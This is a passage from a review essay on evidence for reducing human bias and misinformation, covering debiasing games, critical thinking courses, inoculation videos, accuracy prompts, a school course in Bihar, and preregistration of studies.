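The blog post also reports that games worked better than lectures, and that teaching about several biases together worked better than teaching about one. In the journal article, Swaryandini and colleagues are more cautious and call for more research into which teaching methods work best.

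### Asking people to consider the opposite

The simplest technique is to ask people why their first judgment might be wrong. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a version of it in 1984, using conflicting studies of the death penalty like those in the 1979 experiment. They told some students to be as objective as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Only the second instruction reduced bias. This makes sense if most people think they are already being objective, because the second instruction gives them something specific to check.

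However, judging both studies alike is not always correct. As explained earlier, someone with good reasons for a belief should trust a study less if it contradicts that belief, so rating both studies equally would ignore relevant knowledge. The technique is more useful for people whose prior beliefs are less reliable than they think, but they may not recognize that this describes them.

Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, tried a similar instruction on a harder problem. They gave 293 current and future German police officers the details of a real Dutch murder case, in which a court had convicted an innocent man who had confessed. The officers wrote a first analysis and then read new evidence about when the man had left work. According to this evidence, he had at most seven minutes to find the victims, commit the crime and flee. Half of the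 officers had to list ways the evidence contradicted their first analysis, and the other half listed ways it supported that analysis. The researchers also had some officers name a likely suspect in the first analysis and others describe two possible versions of events.

Neither instruction changed how guilty the officers thought the man was. The average rating in all four groups was between 42 and 45 out of 100. Looking for contradictions did lead officers to propose more next steps that would test an assumption instead of confirming it. But this result is shaky, because two people who scored a sample of the proposals agreed on only 56% of them, and the effect disappeared when the researchers counted only officers who had followed their instructions properly.

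There may also have been little bias to remove. In a small pilot study, people who had read only the first part of the case did not clearly think this man was more likely to be guilty than an unknown person. Lenz and colleagues suggest another reason, that a brief instruction is too weak and investigators need help at every stage of a case. The Dutch police method that inspired the experiment is much longer, and the experiment tested only two parts of it.

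### Games with immediate feedback

Games give people more practice than a single instruction does. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes one called *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, originally made for the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The player searches for a missing neighbor whose employer, a pharmaceutical company, has committed fraud. Along the way she makes decisions that tempt her into bias, eight of them into confirmation bias. After each of three episodes, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased her decisions were and how she could have done better. She then solves practice problems and finds out immediately whether she got them right.

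In one type of problem, a cake turns out well even though the cook replaced the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour. The player has to find out whether the honey made the difference. The game teaches her to bake the next cake with sugar, keeping the margarine and brown flour, even though it is tempting to use honey again. If the cake with sugar is just as good, the honey wasn't the reason.

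Carey Morewedge and colleagues published the first trials of *Missing* and a second game in 2015. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reports that *Missing* reduced confirmation bias and two other biases more than a video about the same biases did, both right after training and eight weeks later. In several trials of other games, the game reduced confirmation bias but the video had no effect on it. Confirmation bias may therefore be easier to reduce than the 2025 review suggests, if many of the courses in that review mainly explained the bias to students.

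But Korteling and colleagues point out that these games teach a narrow skill. A player learns to look for evidence against a hypothesis when someone gives her one to test. That could be useful, but it may not change which facts she remembers or how she interprets an ambiguous news story.

### Teaching rules of evidence

Other courses teach general rules of statistics. For example, a baseball player who has a brilliant first season will usually do worse in the second, because the first was partly luck. Fans who don't know this rule, called regression to the mean, may decide that fame went to his head. In 1986, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues found that students who had taken a statistics course were more likely to use the rule to explain such cases. The effect sizes were between 0.4 and 0.5.

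Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, tested a semester-long university course that teaches a few rules of reasoning. The teacher introduces each rule with an easy case. In one, a person can choose any of three envelopes, finds $5 in the first and takes it without looking in the others. Students readily agree that this is a mistake, which commits them to the rule that one should compare a choice with its alternatives. They spend the rest of the semester on harder cases that mix all the rules together. When they miss a rule, the teacher reminds them of the easy case where they accepted it. Rhymes such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls" help them remember the rules.

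The researchers compared 113 students in this course with 284 in other philosophy courses. In one test question, students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly a 3% fall in the crime rate after a Moldovan anti-crime law showed that the law had worked. The trained students' average fell from 4.3 to 2.7 over the semester, while the other students' average stayed at about 4.6. The largest change was on sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. The trained students' acceptance of such costs as a reason to continue fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the others' stayed at about 5.5. The trained students still accepted good arguments about as readily as before, so they had not just become harder to convince.

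These effects, between 0.91 and 2.01 on four of the five rules, are far above the average of 0.26 in the 2025 review. (On the fifth rule, students had done well from the start.) A semester of practice is probably one reason for the larger effects. But the students chose their own courses, one of the researchers taught the training group, and there was only one question per rule.

Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, tested a lesson on control groups that began with a trick. They studied 1,668 Spanish pupils, about 14 years old, in 40 schools, and assigned whole classes to the lesson or to a talk on astronomy and space travel. In the lesson, an instructor handed out metal rings that supposedly improved physical and mental performance. Volunteers did balance and flexibility exercises first without the ring and then with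 it, so they had already warmed up when they put it on. About 90% of the pupils concluded that the ring worked at least a little. The instructor then revealed that it did nothing and explained how to test it fairly.

The trick was meant to counter the bias blind spot, the tendency to think that only other people make such mistakes. Pupils who have just been fooled by a useless ring will find it harder to think this.

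To test the lesson, the researchers showed each pupil 40 imaginary patients, one at a time. The pupil decided whether to give each patient a drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The drug was useless, since patients had a 75% chance of recovery with or without it. Someone who gives it to 28 patients will see about 21 recover and may credit the drug, although about 9 of the other 12 will recover as well. Psychologists call this mistake a causal illusion. Pupils who had taken the lesson thought the drug was less effective than other pupils did (d = 0.48). They also gave it to 53% of their patients, compared with 66% in the other group, so they saw more untreated patients. Both groups noticed that a second drug, which did work, was effective.

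### How long the training lasts

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested whether training to reduce bias still worked after at least two weeks, or whether it carried over to real behavior unlike anything in the training. They found 12 that met their standards, and 11 of these tested games or videos. Most of the game studies found that people were still less biased after eight or twelve weeks. But in one experiment, the games had lost their advantage over a video by the twelfth week. In another, a game and a slideshow each lost much of their effect within four weeks, and only people who had used both kept the full benefit.

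Some of the apparent retention could come from practice with the test. In one trial, people who watched a video unrelated to bias also showed less bias eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who played the games. A study therefore needs an untrained group that takes the same tests at the same times.

In the Spanish trial's follow-up, six months after the lesson, Martínez and colleagues tested 257 of the trained pupils and 96 others from the same schools. This time the pupils had to judge whether an injection would make evil aliens harmless. The trained pupils were still less prone to the causal illusion, with an effect of 0.27, a little over half of the original. However, the comparison was not quite equal, because only the trained pupils had done a similar task six months before. They could apply the lesson to an unfamiliar subject, but the problem had the same structure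 as the earlier one.

Bishop and colleagues waited the longest to retest students, sixteen months, and used new questions. Of their 397 students, 94 took this test, and 28 of those had taken the critical thinking course. These 28 still did better than the others on the same four rules. The published effect sizes for this group, between 0.83 and 1.06, combine all three tests, so they do not measure how much of the benefit remained at the end. The gap between the groups in comparing a choice with its alternatives was 3.1 points at the end of the semester and 2.6 points sixteen months later. The gap on regression to the mean shrank from 2.8 points to 1.1, and the new questions could explain part of that drop.

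### From the classroom to a decision

Korteling and colleagues accepted only one study as a real test of transfer, Sellier and colleagues' experiment with the game *Missing*. A business school in Paris offered the game to its students as free training. Some students played it before working on a business case in one of their ordinary classes, and others played it afterwards. Nobody told them the case was connected to the game.

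The case puts the student in charge of a car racing team that must decide whether to race on a cold day. It is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after a cold-weather launch in 1986. The potential rewards favor racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed, with no obvious pattern. A second graph shows the races without a failure. Only students who compare the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

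Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% made the wrong decision, which was to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. For every seven or eight students who took the training, about one more made the right decision. The fall from 72.2% to 58.8% is a relative reduction of 19%, but Korteling and colleagues misread that figure as transfer in only 19% of the students and dismiss the result.

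The students were not assigned at random, and those who signed up for early sessions may have been more careful people. They scored slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test. But when Sellier and colleagues looked only at students who played within three days before or after the case, the difference was larger (48.0% compared with 72.7%), which counts against this explanation.

A more serious worry is that the right answer was also the cautious one, so training that only made people more cautious would have looked like a success. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, although this did not statistically explain why fewer of them raced. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have shown whether the training improved their reasoning or only made them more cautious.

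In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They seem to have put less effort into justifying the tempting option, though they may have thought of these reasons only after deciding.

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, used the same racing case for teaching rather than testing. Their participants included 56 experts who help a European government assess dangers such as floods and pandemics, and 116 master's students. Both groups showed less confirmation bias after a 15-minute lecture and a group discussion of the case. The experts started out less biased than the students but improved about as much.

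This was a before-and-after comparison with no untrained group, and the second test came in the same session, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement. The tests were also hypothesis-testing puzzles, some of them about national risks, and the study did not check whether the analysts' actual risk assessments became more accurate. (A later section covers the training of forecasters, whose predictions researchers can compare with events.)

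### Neutral puzzles and cherished beliefs

Skills learned on neutral puzzles about honey cakes, imaginary drugs or Moldovan crime may not carry over to beliefs that people care about, which are the ones that make people want debiasing for society at large. Kunda's theory suggests that this could happen because people's wishes affect which rules of reasoning they apply. If so, a partisan who has taken a course on control groups could still demand one from every study she dislikes and forget to ask for one when a study suits her. Bishop and colleagues themselves mention the death penalty as a question that people might settle by ideology if they don't recognize that a rule applies.

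*Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* (Ferrari, 2026) tested a warning directly on political opinions. People tend to support a policy more when they hear that their party supports it. According to University at Buffalo's *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, 798 American adults gave their views on eight policies, some after learning which party supported each one. Some also read a warning that relying too much on endorsements can mislead, because parties occasionally back policies their own voters would reject on reflection.

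When the Republicans were the party in favor, the warning reduced the influence of that information by 13.8 percentage points among Republicans. Among Democrats, the warning reduced it by 6 points, which was only marginally significant. When the parties' positions were reversed, the warning had no significant effect on either group. The evidence for the warning therefore comes mainly from one of four comparisons, and Ferrari offers no firm explanation for the difference.

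It's also unclear whether people who ignored their party judged policies better, since trusting one's party can be reasonable. The warning did make people less confident that they could guess what a policy involved from the party behind it, which seems a sensible change. But there are no agreed correct answers to check policy opinions against, so the experiment can't show that those opinions improved.

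In *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* (2025), 1,026 Democrats and Republicans read true and false political news. Those whom the researchers first made aware of their own biases reported fewer false memories, and in particular fewer that suited their politics. The effect was somewhat stronger among people who had experienced their own bias during the exercise, which supports the thinking behind the Spanish ring. Together with Ferrari's result, this suggests that training can have some effect on political material, but neither experiment taught a skill and then tested it months later on a cherished belief.

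Even a course that worked would have to attract the people who need it. Most of these trials took place in schools and universities, where students were easy to reach, but people who think themselves unbiased are less likely to volunteer. Heerma van Voss and colleagues suggest that this blind spot may be one reason few risk analysts use debiasing techniques, though doubts about whether the techniques work may be another.

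People will volunteer for training if they expect to benefit from it. At the business school in Paris, 316 of 318 students signed up for the game after the school told them that it could improve their "managerial decision-making ability". A committed partisan gets no such reward for learning to find fault with her own side, so she has less reason to volunteer. Lessons that are part of the school day, such as media-literacy courses, don't rely on volunteers.

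## Campaigns, school courses and schooling laws: evidence from whole populations

A remedy's effect on a whole population depends on how many people it reaches, how much it helps them and how much of that help lasts. Suppose a course in judging the news raises people's scores by 5 points on a 100-point test. If 40% of the population takes the course and keeps half the gain, the population's average score rises by 0.4 × 5 × 0.5, or 1 point.

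A remedy that does well on one of these numbers often does badly on another. The semester-long critical thinking course in the previous section had large effects that were still visible sixteen months later, but only 113 students took it. An online advertisement can reach millions of people in two weeks, but it has about a minute to teach them, and many will skip it. The multiplication is only a rough guide, because people who learn something may pass it on to their families, and those who skip a campaign may be the ones who would have gained most.

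### From academic trials to government programs

The effect on each person also tends to shrink. The best evidence comes from nudges, small changes in how an organization presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials by two teams that work with American governments. Nudges raised the share of people who did what the organization wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 points in the government trials, which covered 23 million people.

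DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. According to an earlier version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), the typical academic trial had 484 people in each treatment group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. An estimate therefore had to exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points and journals publish only significant successes, every published estimate from trials of this size will be at least three times too high. The government teams' trials typically had 10,006 people in each group, and the teams kept records of every trial, including the failures.

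Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges. Academics more often dealt with people in person, while the government teams relied more on letters and emails. People who forecast the government results mostly overestimated them, with a median guess of 4 points, although those who ran nudges for a living came close, at 1.95 points.

These trials measured behavior, such as enrolling in a savings plan, so their results don't justify dividing every debiasing result by six. But most debiasing trials are also small and academic, and reviewers have found signs of selective publication among them too.

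### Inoculation by video

Inoculation, named after vaccination, is a method of training people to resist manipulation. A teacher or video warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explains what is wrong with it. People who learn to recognize a technique may be able to resist future rumors that use it.

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested 90-second videos that used harmless, funny examples to explain five manipulation techniques. One is the false dichotomy, which presents two options as the only ones, as in the claim that we must either improve our schools or deal with street crime. In six online experiments with 6,464 Americans, some watched one of these videos and others watched a video about freezer burn. Those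 who watched an inoculation video were better at recognizing its technique in invented social media posts, with effects between 0.28 and 0.68. The effects on their ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones were smaller, between 0.10 and 0.44.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Over 15 days, YouTube showed them to about 5.4 million Americans, of whom about 967,000 (18%) watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of these viewers saw a headline and a question about which technique, if any, it contained. A comparison group of similar users who had not seen a video answered the same questions. In all, 22,632 people answered.

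The viewers recognized the techniques about 5% more often. The effect size was 0.09 on a scale for percentages that can be read roughly like d. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.10 was the smallest effect that would interest them. The same two videos had produced effects of 0.49 to 0.68 in the online experiments.

The true effect may be even smaller than 0.09. The viewers had chosen not to skip the advertisement, but the comparison group had not been selected in this way, so the viewers may have been more attentive to begin with. Roozenbeek and colleagues also did not test anyone after the first day, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. But each view cost only about five cents.

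Google later ran an inoculation campaign that reached 21 million Germans. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) points out that the researchers again measured success by asking people directly about the techniques. People scrolling through social media get no such question, so they would have to remember the lesson unprompted.

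Wang and colleagues tested whether they do. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed, watched either the video on emotional language or an unrelated one, and then resumed scrolling. When the feed contained real tweets, the video had almost no effect on how long people looked at emotional posts or on whether they liked or shared them. It also did not reduce sharing when the feed contained invented posts that used several different techniques. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when all the posts came from the set written to test emotional language, and then only slightly (d = 0.16).

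A real feed has more distractions, and these participants could not skip the video. However, an emotional tweet isn't necessarily manipulative, and someone who learned the lesson may still share an angry post about a real injustice. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) reports a British experiment with 2,430 people that used real misinformation instead. Inoculation reduced engagement with false posts on a simulated platform more than labels marking posts as false did. So inoculation can affect people's behaviour as well as their quiz answers, but its effect on behaviour isn't reliable.

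### Better judgment or more suspicion

People who have just learned about manipulation may simply trust everything less. Suppose they read 100 true stories and 100 false ones, and before training they judge 60 of the false stories and 20 of the true ones to be false. If after training they judge 70 of the false stories and 28 of the true ones to be false, they have only become more suspicious.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates these two changes. It assumes that each story seems more or less dubious to a reader, who calls it false if it seems dubious enough. Someone who becomes more suspicious lowers the point at which she calls a story false. Someone whose judgment improves finds that true and false stories seem more different from each other. The measure of judgment is

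d′ = z(share of false stories called false) − z(share of true stories called false)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. In the example, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84) before training and 0.52 − (−0.58) afterwards, which is 1.1 both times. A researcher who only subtracted one percentage from the other would see the gap grow from 40 points to 42 and might report a small improvement.

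More suspicion does the most harm where most news is true. If 5% of stories are false, then in every 200 stories they read, the trained readers in this example will catch one more false story and wrongly reject about 15 more true ones. As explained earlier, people already make slightly larger errors about true news than about false news.

Stafford reports in *Helping people spot misinformation* that Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham applied this test to earlier inoculation studies in 2023 and found that people had become more suspicious but no better at telling true news from false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found instead that they had become better at telling true news from false, but no more suspicious.

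Stafford is inclined to believe the newer result, but notes that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If they share a flaw, such as false stories with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, having 33 of them doesn't help much. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combines 30 experiments with 30,530 people and supports the critics. Inoculation and media-literacy training made people more likely to call news false, but no better at telling true news from false. Paying people for accuracy did make them better at telling the two apart.

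Sacha Altay and Jan Pfänder, whose review of how people judge news appears in an earlier section, are running another reanalysis. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* describes their plan to collect raw data from many research groups and calculate both measures for every experiment. Their interim results, in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), covered 13 experiments, most of them on warning labels and literacy tips and none on inoculation. They concluded that it was "not (yet) clear" whether such methods improve judgment or only increase skepticism.

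Other remedies face the same objection. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The interventions reduced belief in false claims but also made people more skeptical in general.

Differences in test material probably explain part of the disagreement about inoculation. A video on emotional language helps with posts that researchers have written to display such language, but not with false news stories that are calm or true ones that are upsetting. Teaching people to check who is behind a story looks more promising. In an experiment with 1,336 people, those who learned to consult outside sources came to trust true news more and false news less, while those who learned to look for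 warning signs in the text became more skeptical of both.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) reviewed 64 experiments on teaching people to assess sources and found an average effect of 0.42. The most effective method was lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to read about its publisher on other sites, as professional fact-checkers do. But results varied so much that a similar new study could plausibly find anything from a harmful effect of −0.33 to a very large benefit of 1.17.

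### Reminding people to think about accuracy

A lighter remedy is the accuracy prompt, a short message that reminds people to consider whether something is true before they share it. It contains no information about any particular story, so it can work only if people sometimes share things they would doubt if they stopped to think, as the payment experiments in an earlier section suggest they do. It won't stop someone who has thought about a false story and believes it.

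In 20 survey experiments with 26,863 people, accuracy prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10% compared with a control group. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, then tested the prompts as advertisements on Facebook and Twitter. The Facebook trial included 33 million users. Among those who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the advertisement reduced the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%. In the Twitter trial, users saw three prompts a day for more than a week, and misinformation sharing also fell.

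The 2.6% reduction is relative to the original risk. If 10% of these users would otherwise have shared misinformation in that hour, the prompt lowered this to 9.74%, or one fewer person for every 385 who saw it. Lin and colleagues describe the effects as typical of online advertising. Prompting people would cost a platform almost nothing, so even an effect this small might be worthwhile. But the Facebook result covers only an hour, so a platform would probably have to keep repeating the prompt, and users might learn to ignore it.

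The trials also measured sharing rather than belief. The 30-experiment review that supported inoculation's critics found that accuracy prompts had no significant effect on how well people judged news or how suspicious they were. Prompts may therefore reduce how much misinformation other people see without changing what their recipients believe.

### A four-month course in Bihar

Schools can give the problem more time than any advertisement. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested a course in Bihar, India's poorest state, with 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages. To their knowledge, it was the first randomized trial of a sustained classroom course against misinformation. Only 19% of the students said they used the internet, so most got their information from family and neighbors.

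The course consisted of four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Students learned what misinformation is and what harm it does, how biases affect people's thinking, and how to assess sources and check claims. In the last class, they practiced talking to relatives who spread false stories. In one exercise, one student played a parent who repeats a rumor at dinner and another played the child who responds. All the examples were about health.

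A state agency offered the classes after school in community libraries and gave students a certificate for completing them. Families signed up without knowing which subject they would get, and the researchers then randomly assigned about half of the villages to the course. Students in the other villages took four classes in conversational English. On average, students attended about three of the four classes, and 53% attended all of them. The results include everyone assigned to the course, even those who missed classes.

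In the weeks after the course, the researchers visited the students at home and asked them to judge eight health claims, only two of which had come up in class. Four months after the course, they telephoned a random sample of 2,059 students and one parent or guardian of each. By then India had held a general election, so they added political stories that had spread during the campaign. The gains, in standard deviations, were as follows:

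| Outcome | Soon after the course | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true health claims from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Telling true political news from false | not measured | 0.31 |
| Telling reliable sources from unreliable ones | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Deciding which health claims to share | 0.21 | not measured |
| Preferring scientific medicine | 0.21 | not measured |
| Parents telling true health claims from false ones | not measured | 0.27 |

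The political result is the most striking because the course had avoided politics, so students must have applied what they had learned to a new subject. Much of the training in the previous section had not shown this. The gain was no smaller in households that supported one party than in those that supported another, which suggests that party loyalty did not weaken the effect. However, the researchers had to estimate each household's politics by asking local leaders how its caste usually voted.

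The parents' result is harder to interpret. They gained as much as their children without attending any classes. They may well have learned from the students, who took home printed summaries and had to discuss the lessons with their families. But the researchers questioned parent and child in the same household, so some parents may have picked up answers from their children around the time of the call. If children do teach their parents, a school course reaches far more people than the students enrolled in it.

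The objection about general suspicion applies here too. Students who had taken the course became less likely to believe false claims, such as that cow urine cures Covid-19, but at first they also became slightly less likely to believe true ones. The true claims were a weak test, because nearly everyone already believed them, and only an extremely suspicious student would doubt, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer. Four months later, belief in true claims about health or politics was not significantly lower among students who had taken the course. Amar and colleagues add that some extra suspicion would be reasonable in Bihar, where people tend to believe nearly everything they hear. For example, 55% of students who had not taken the course thought that exorcism could cure snake bites.

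Overall, the course had no effect on whether students chose a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine in a subscription lottery, or on whether they volunteered as "truth ambassadors" to help dispel rumors in a crisis. Boys became more willing to volunteer but girls did not, perhaps because it is harder for girls in Bihar to take a public role. The researchers could not check whether more of the students got vaccinated.

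Amar and colleagues estimate that the course cost $4.84 per student, or less than $1 if ordinary public school teachers taught it and startup costs were left out. For the trial, the researchers' partner organization instead chose 50 people from 400 applicants, including journalists and fact-checkers, because Bihar's public school teachers are overworked and often absent. The English classes had different teachers, so some of the measured effect may come from better teaching rather than from the content. A government that used its existing teachers to save money might therefore lose part of the effect, much as nudges had less effect when governments sent letters instead of dealing with people in person.

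Governments also have to be willing to put such a course in schools. The journalist Chana Schoenberger reports a concern that politicians who benefit from misinformation may not do so.

### Why shorter courses did less

Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* reports an earlier trial with 1,224 people in India, which found no effect from an hour of in-person media-literacy training during the 2019 election. According to Amar and colleagues, a short list of tips for spotting false news helped Indians who used the internet and spoke English, but had no effect when researchers presented them face to face in places with less internet access. A version of inoculation adapted for use offline in India also failed.

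The obvious difference is time. Students in Bihar had up to six hours of classes, and each class reviewed earlier material. Those who attended only one class showed no benefit, and most benefits appeared only after three classes, though students who kept coming may have been keener from the start. Across 49 experiments on media literacy, courses with several sessions also had larger effects than single sessions.

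But the Bihar course differed from the failed ones in other ways. Its students were teenagers, its examples avoided politics, and a trusted government agency backed it. The trial tested all of these together, so we can't tell which are necessary. Badrinathan is now involved in a study in Brazilian public schools that compares two ways of teaching media literacy.

### Compulsory schooling and superstition

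General education reaches more people, and for longer, than any course about misinformation. Educated people tend to be less superstitious, but school may not be the cause, because they also tend to come from richer families and may have been more skeptical as children.

Laws that raise the school-leaving age offer a way around this problem. For example, someone born just before the cutoff could leave at 14, while someone born just after it had to stay until 15, but the two should otherwise be much alike. Suppose such a law adds half a year to average schooling, because many people would have stayed on anyway, and belief in lucky charms is 2 points lower among everyone subject to the law. If the law changed beliefs only through schooling, an extra year of school lowers belief by 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4 points.

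The economists Naci Mocan and Luiza Pogorelova used this approach with reforms from the 1960s and 1970s in 11 European countries. They found that decades later, people who had to stay in school longer were less religious and less likely to believe in lucky charms or take horoscopes into account in daily life. This is some of the best evidence that a public policy can have a lasting effect on what a population believes.

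This is weaker evidence about how schooling changes beliefs. Longer schooling may teach people to reason, but it may also lead to better jobs and so less need for comforting beliefs, or teach people to hide beliefs that would sound foolish to a pollster. The estimate also applies only to people who would have left school early without the law, so it can't show what another year of university would do. Few people would lose friends by giving up horoscopes, but political beliefs may be different, since educated Americans were almost as partisan as others when they sorted facts from opinions.

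### What societies believe, and how they treat their beliefs

Belief in witchcraft shows how much societies can differ. The economist Boris Gershman assembled survey answers from more than 140,000 people in 95 countries and territories. Over 40% believed that some people can harm others by casting curses or spells, but the share ranged from about 9% in Sweden to about 90% in Tunisia. The belief was less common among educated and financially secure people, and more common in countries with weak institutions.

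These are correlations, so they can't show that schools or courts reduce belief in witchcraft. Where courts don't work, fear of a neighbor's curse may keep people honest, and the belief would then serve a purpose that science lessons can't. Belief in witchcraft may also make people trust one another less, which would make good institutions harder to build.

Change over time is a better guide than differences between countries, but for most beliefs nobody asked the same question decades ago. Conspiracy theories are an exception. In 2022, the political scientist Joseph Uscinski and colleagues found no systematic increase in belief in them, though many people think it has soared. Some theories had gained believers and others had lost them. The researchers compared old and new polls on 46 theories in the United States, with some polls half a century apart, and on six theories in six European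 countries. They also tracked Americans' general tendency to see conspiracies between 2012 and 2021.

This counts against the idea that social media has made people much more prone to conspiracy theories. It also gives little sign that education has made them less prone, since Americans spent far longer in school at the end of that half-century than at the beginning. Polls about particular theories can also miss what matters most here, which is how people hold their beliefs. A man who stops believing that the moon landings were faked and starts believing that a vaccine contains microchips may be just as sure of the new belief and just as unwilling to hear the case against it.

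A society can likewise give up a false belief without getting any better at noticing its mistakes. To measure whether it has got better, researchers would have to test whether people look for evidence against their own side and change their minds when they find it. Hardly any of the trials and surveys in this section tested this. The Bihar course came closest, because one of its four classes dealt with confirmation bias and other distortions. Afterwards, the students were better at judging claims, but no better than others at answering questions about these biases.

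Conversely, a society can change how it treats a belief that many people still hold. The British Parliament abolished the crime of witchcraft in 1736. Fifteen years later, a mob in Tring, Hertfordshire, killed an old woman, Ruth Osborne, because they thought she was a witch, and a court had the ringleader hanged for murder. Many local people still believed in witches, but they could no longer get a court to act on that belief.

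## Scientific procedure and forecasting: getting accuracy from biased people

A law can stop people from acting on a false belief. Some institutions attempt the harder task of reaching accurate conclusions while their members stay biased. They do this with rules that specify in advance what will count as being wrong.

The timing matters because people can usually find support for the conclusion they want once they have the results. Suppose a researcher's new drug fails to lower blood pressure. She may notice that it helped patients under 60, or that patients slept better, and sincerely decide that it works. If she had to name blood pressure as the test before the trial began, she can't report the trial as a success, even if she still believes in the drug.

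### Reviewing a study before it has results

Scientific journals usually decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results. Editors tend to prefer clear, positive findings, so researchers have a reason to produce them. Reviewers may also judge a study's methods by whether they like its conclusion, as the journal article *Registered Reports* points out. The students in the 1979 death penalty experiment judged studies this way.

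For a registered report, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis to a journal before they collect any data. Reviewers criticize the plan and the researchers revise it. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. The researchers then carry out the study and submit the finished paper. The reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the evidence, but they can't raise new objections to the methods. Researchers may add analyses they thought of later, as long as they label them as such.

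Psychology journals began offering this format in 2013, and by 2021 over 300 journals in various fields had adopted it. (A journal of parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar claims, had quietly done the same from 1976 to 1992.)

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

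The 96% confirmation rate is the stranger figure because, as Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology*, many psychology studies are known to be too small to reliably detect the effects they look for. Suppose psychologists test 100 hypotheses, of which 80 are true, and each study has a 60% chance of detecting a real effect. They will confirm 48 of the true hypotheses and, by chance, about one of the false ones, for a total of 49%. To reach 96% honestly, they would have to test almost only true hypotheses and almost never miss a real effect. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, says that either all the theories are correct or the literature is biased, and that large replication projects point to bias.

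The 44% may have other causes. Researchers may test riskier hypotheses when they know a journal will publish their study whatever the result. Many early registered reports repeated earlier studies, sometimes because people doubted the original findings. The format may also attract unusually careful researchers. All of these could lower the success rate of registered reports, but none explains why nearly every ordinary paper succeeds. So the new procedure probably accounts for a good part of the 52-point gap, though nobody knows how much. Experts could help settle this by rating the plausibility of both sets of hypotheses without seeing the results.

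Researchers can also preregister a study by publicly recording their plan without journal review, but this is easier to evade. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. About 52% of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. Adding a hypothesis is harmless if researchers disclose it, but readers will rarely check the plan themselves, so someone else needs to enforce it.

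### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine adopted preregistration earlier. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

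Registration could cause such a drop by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. If a treatment does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The later trials give some direct support for this explanation. In 12 of the 25, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose which outcome to report as the main one, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, close to the old rate.

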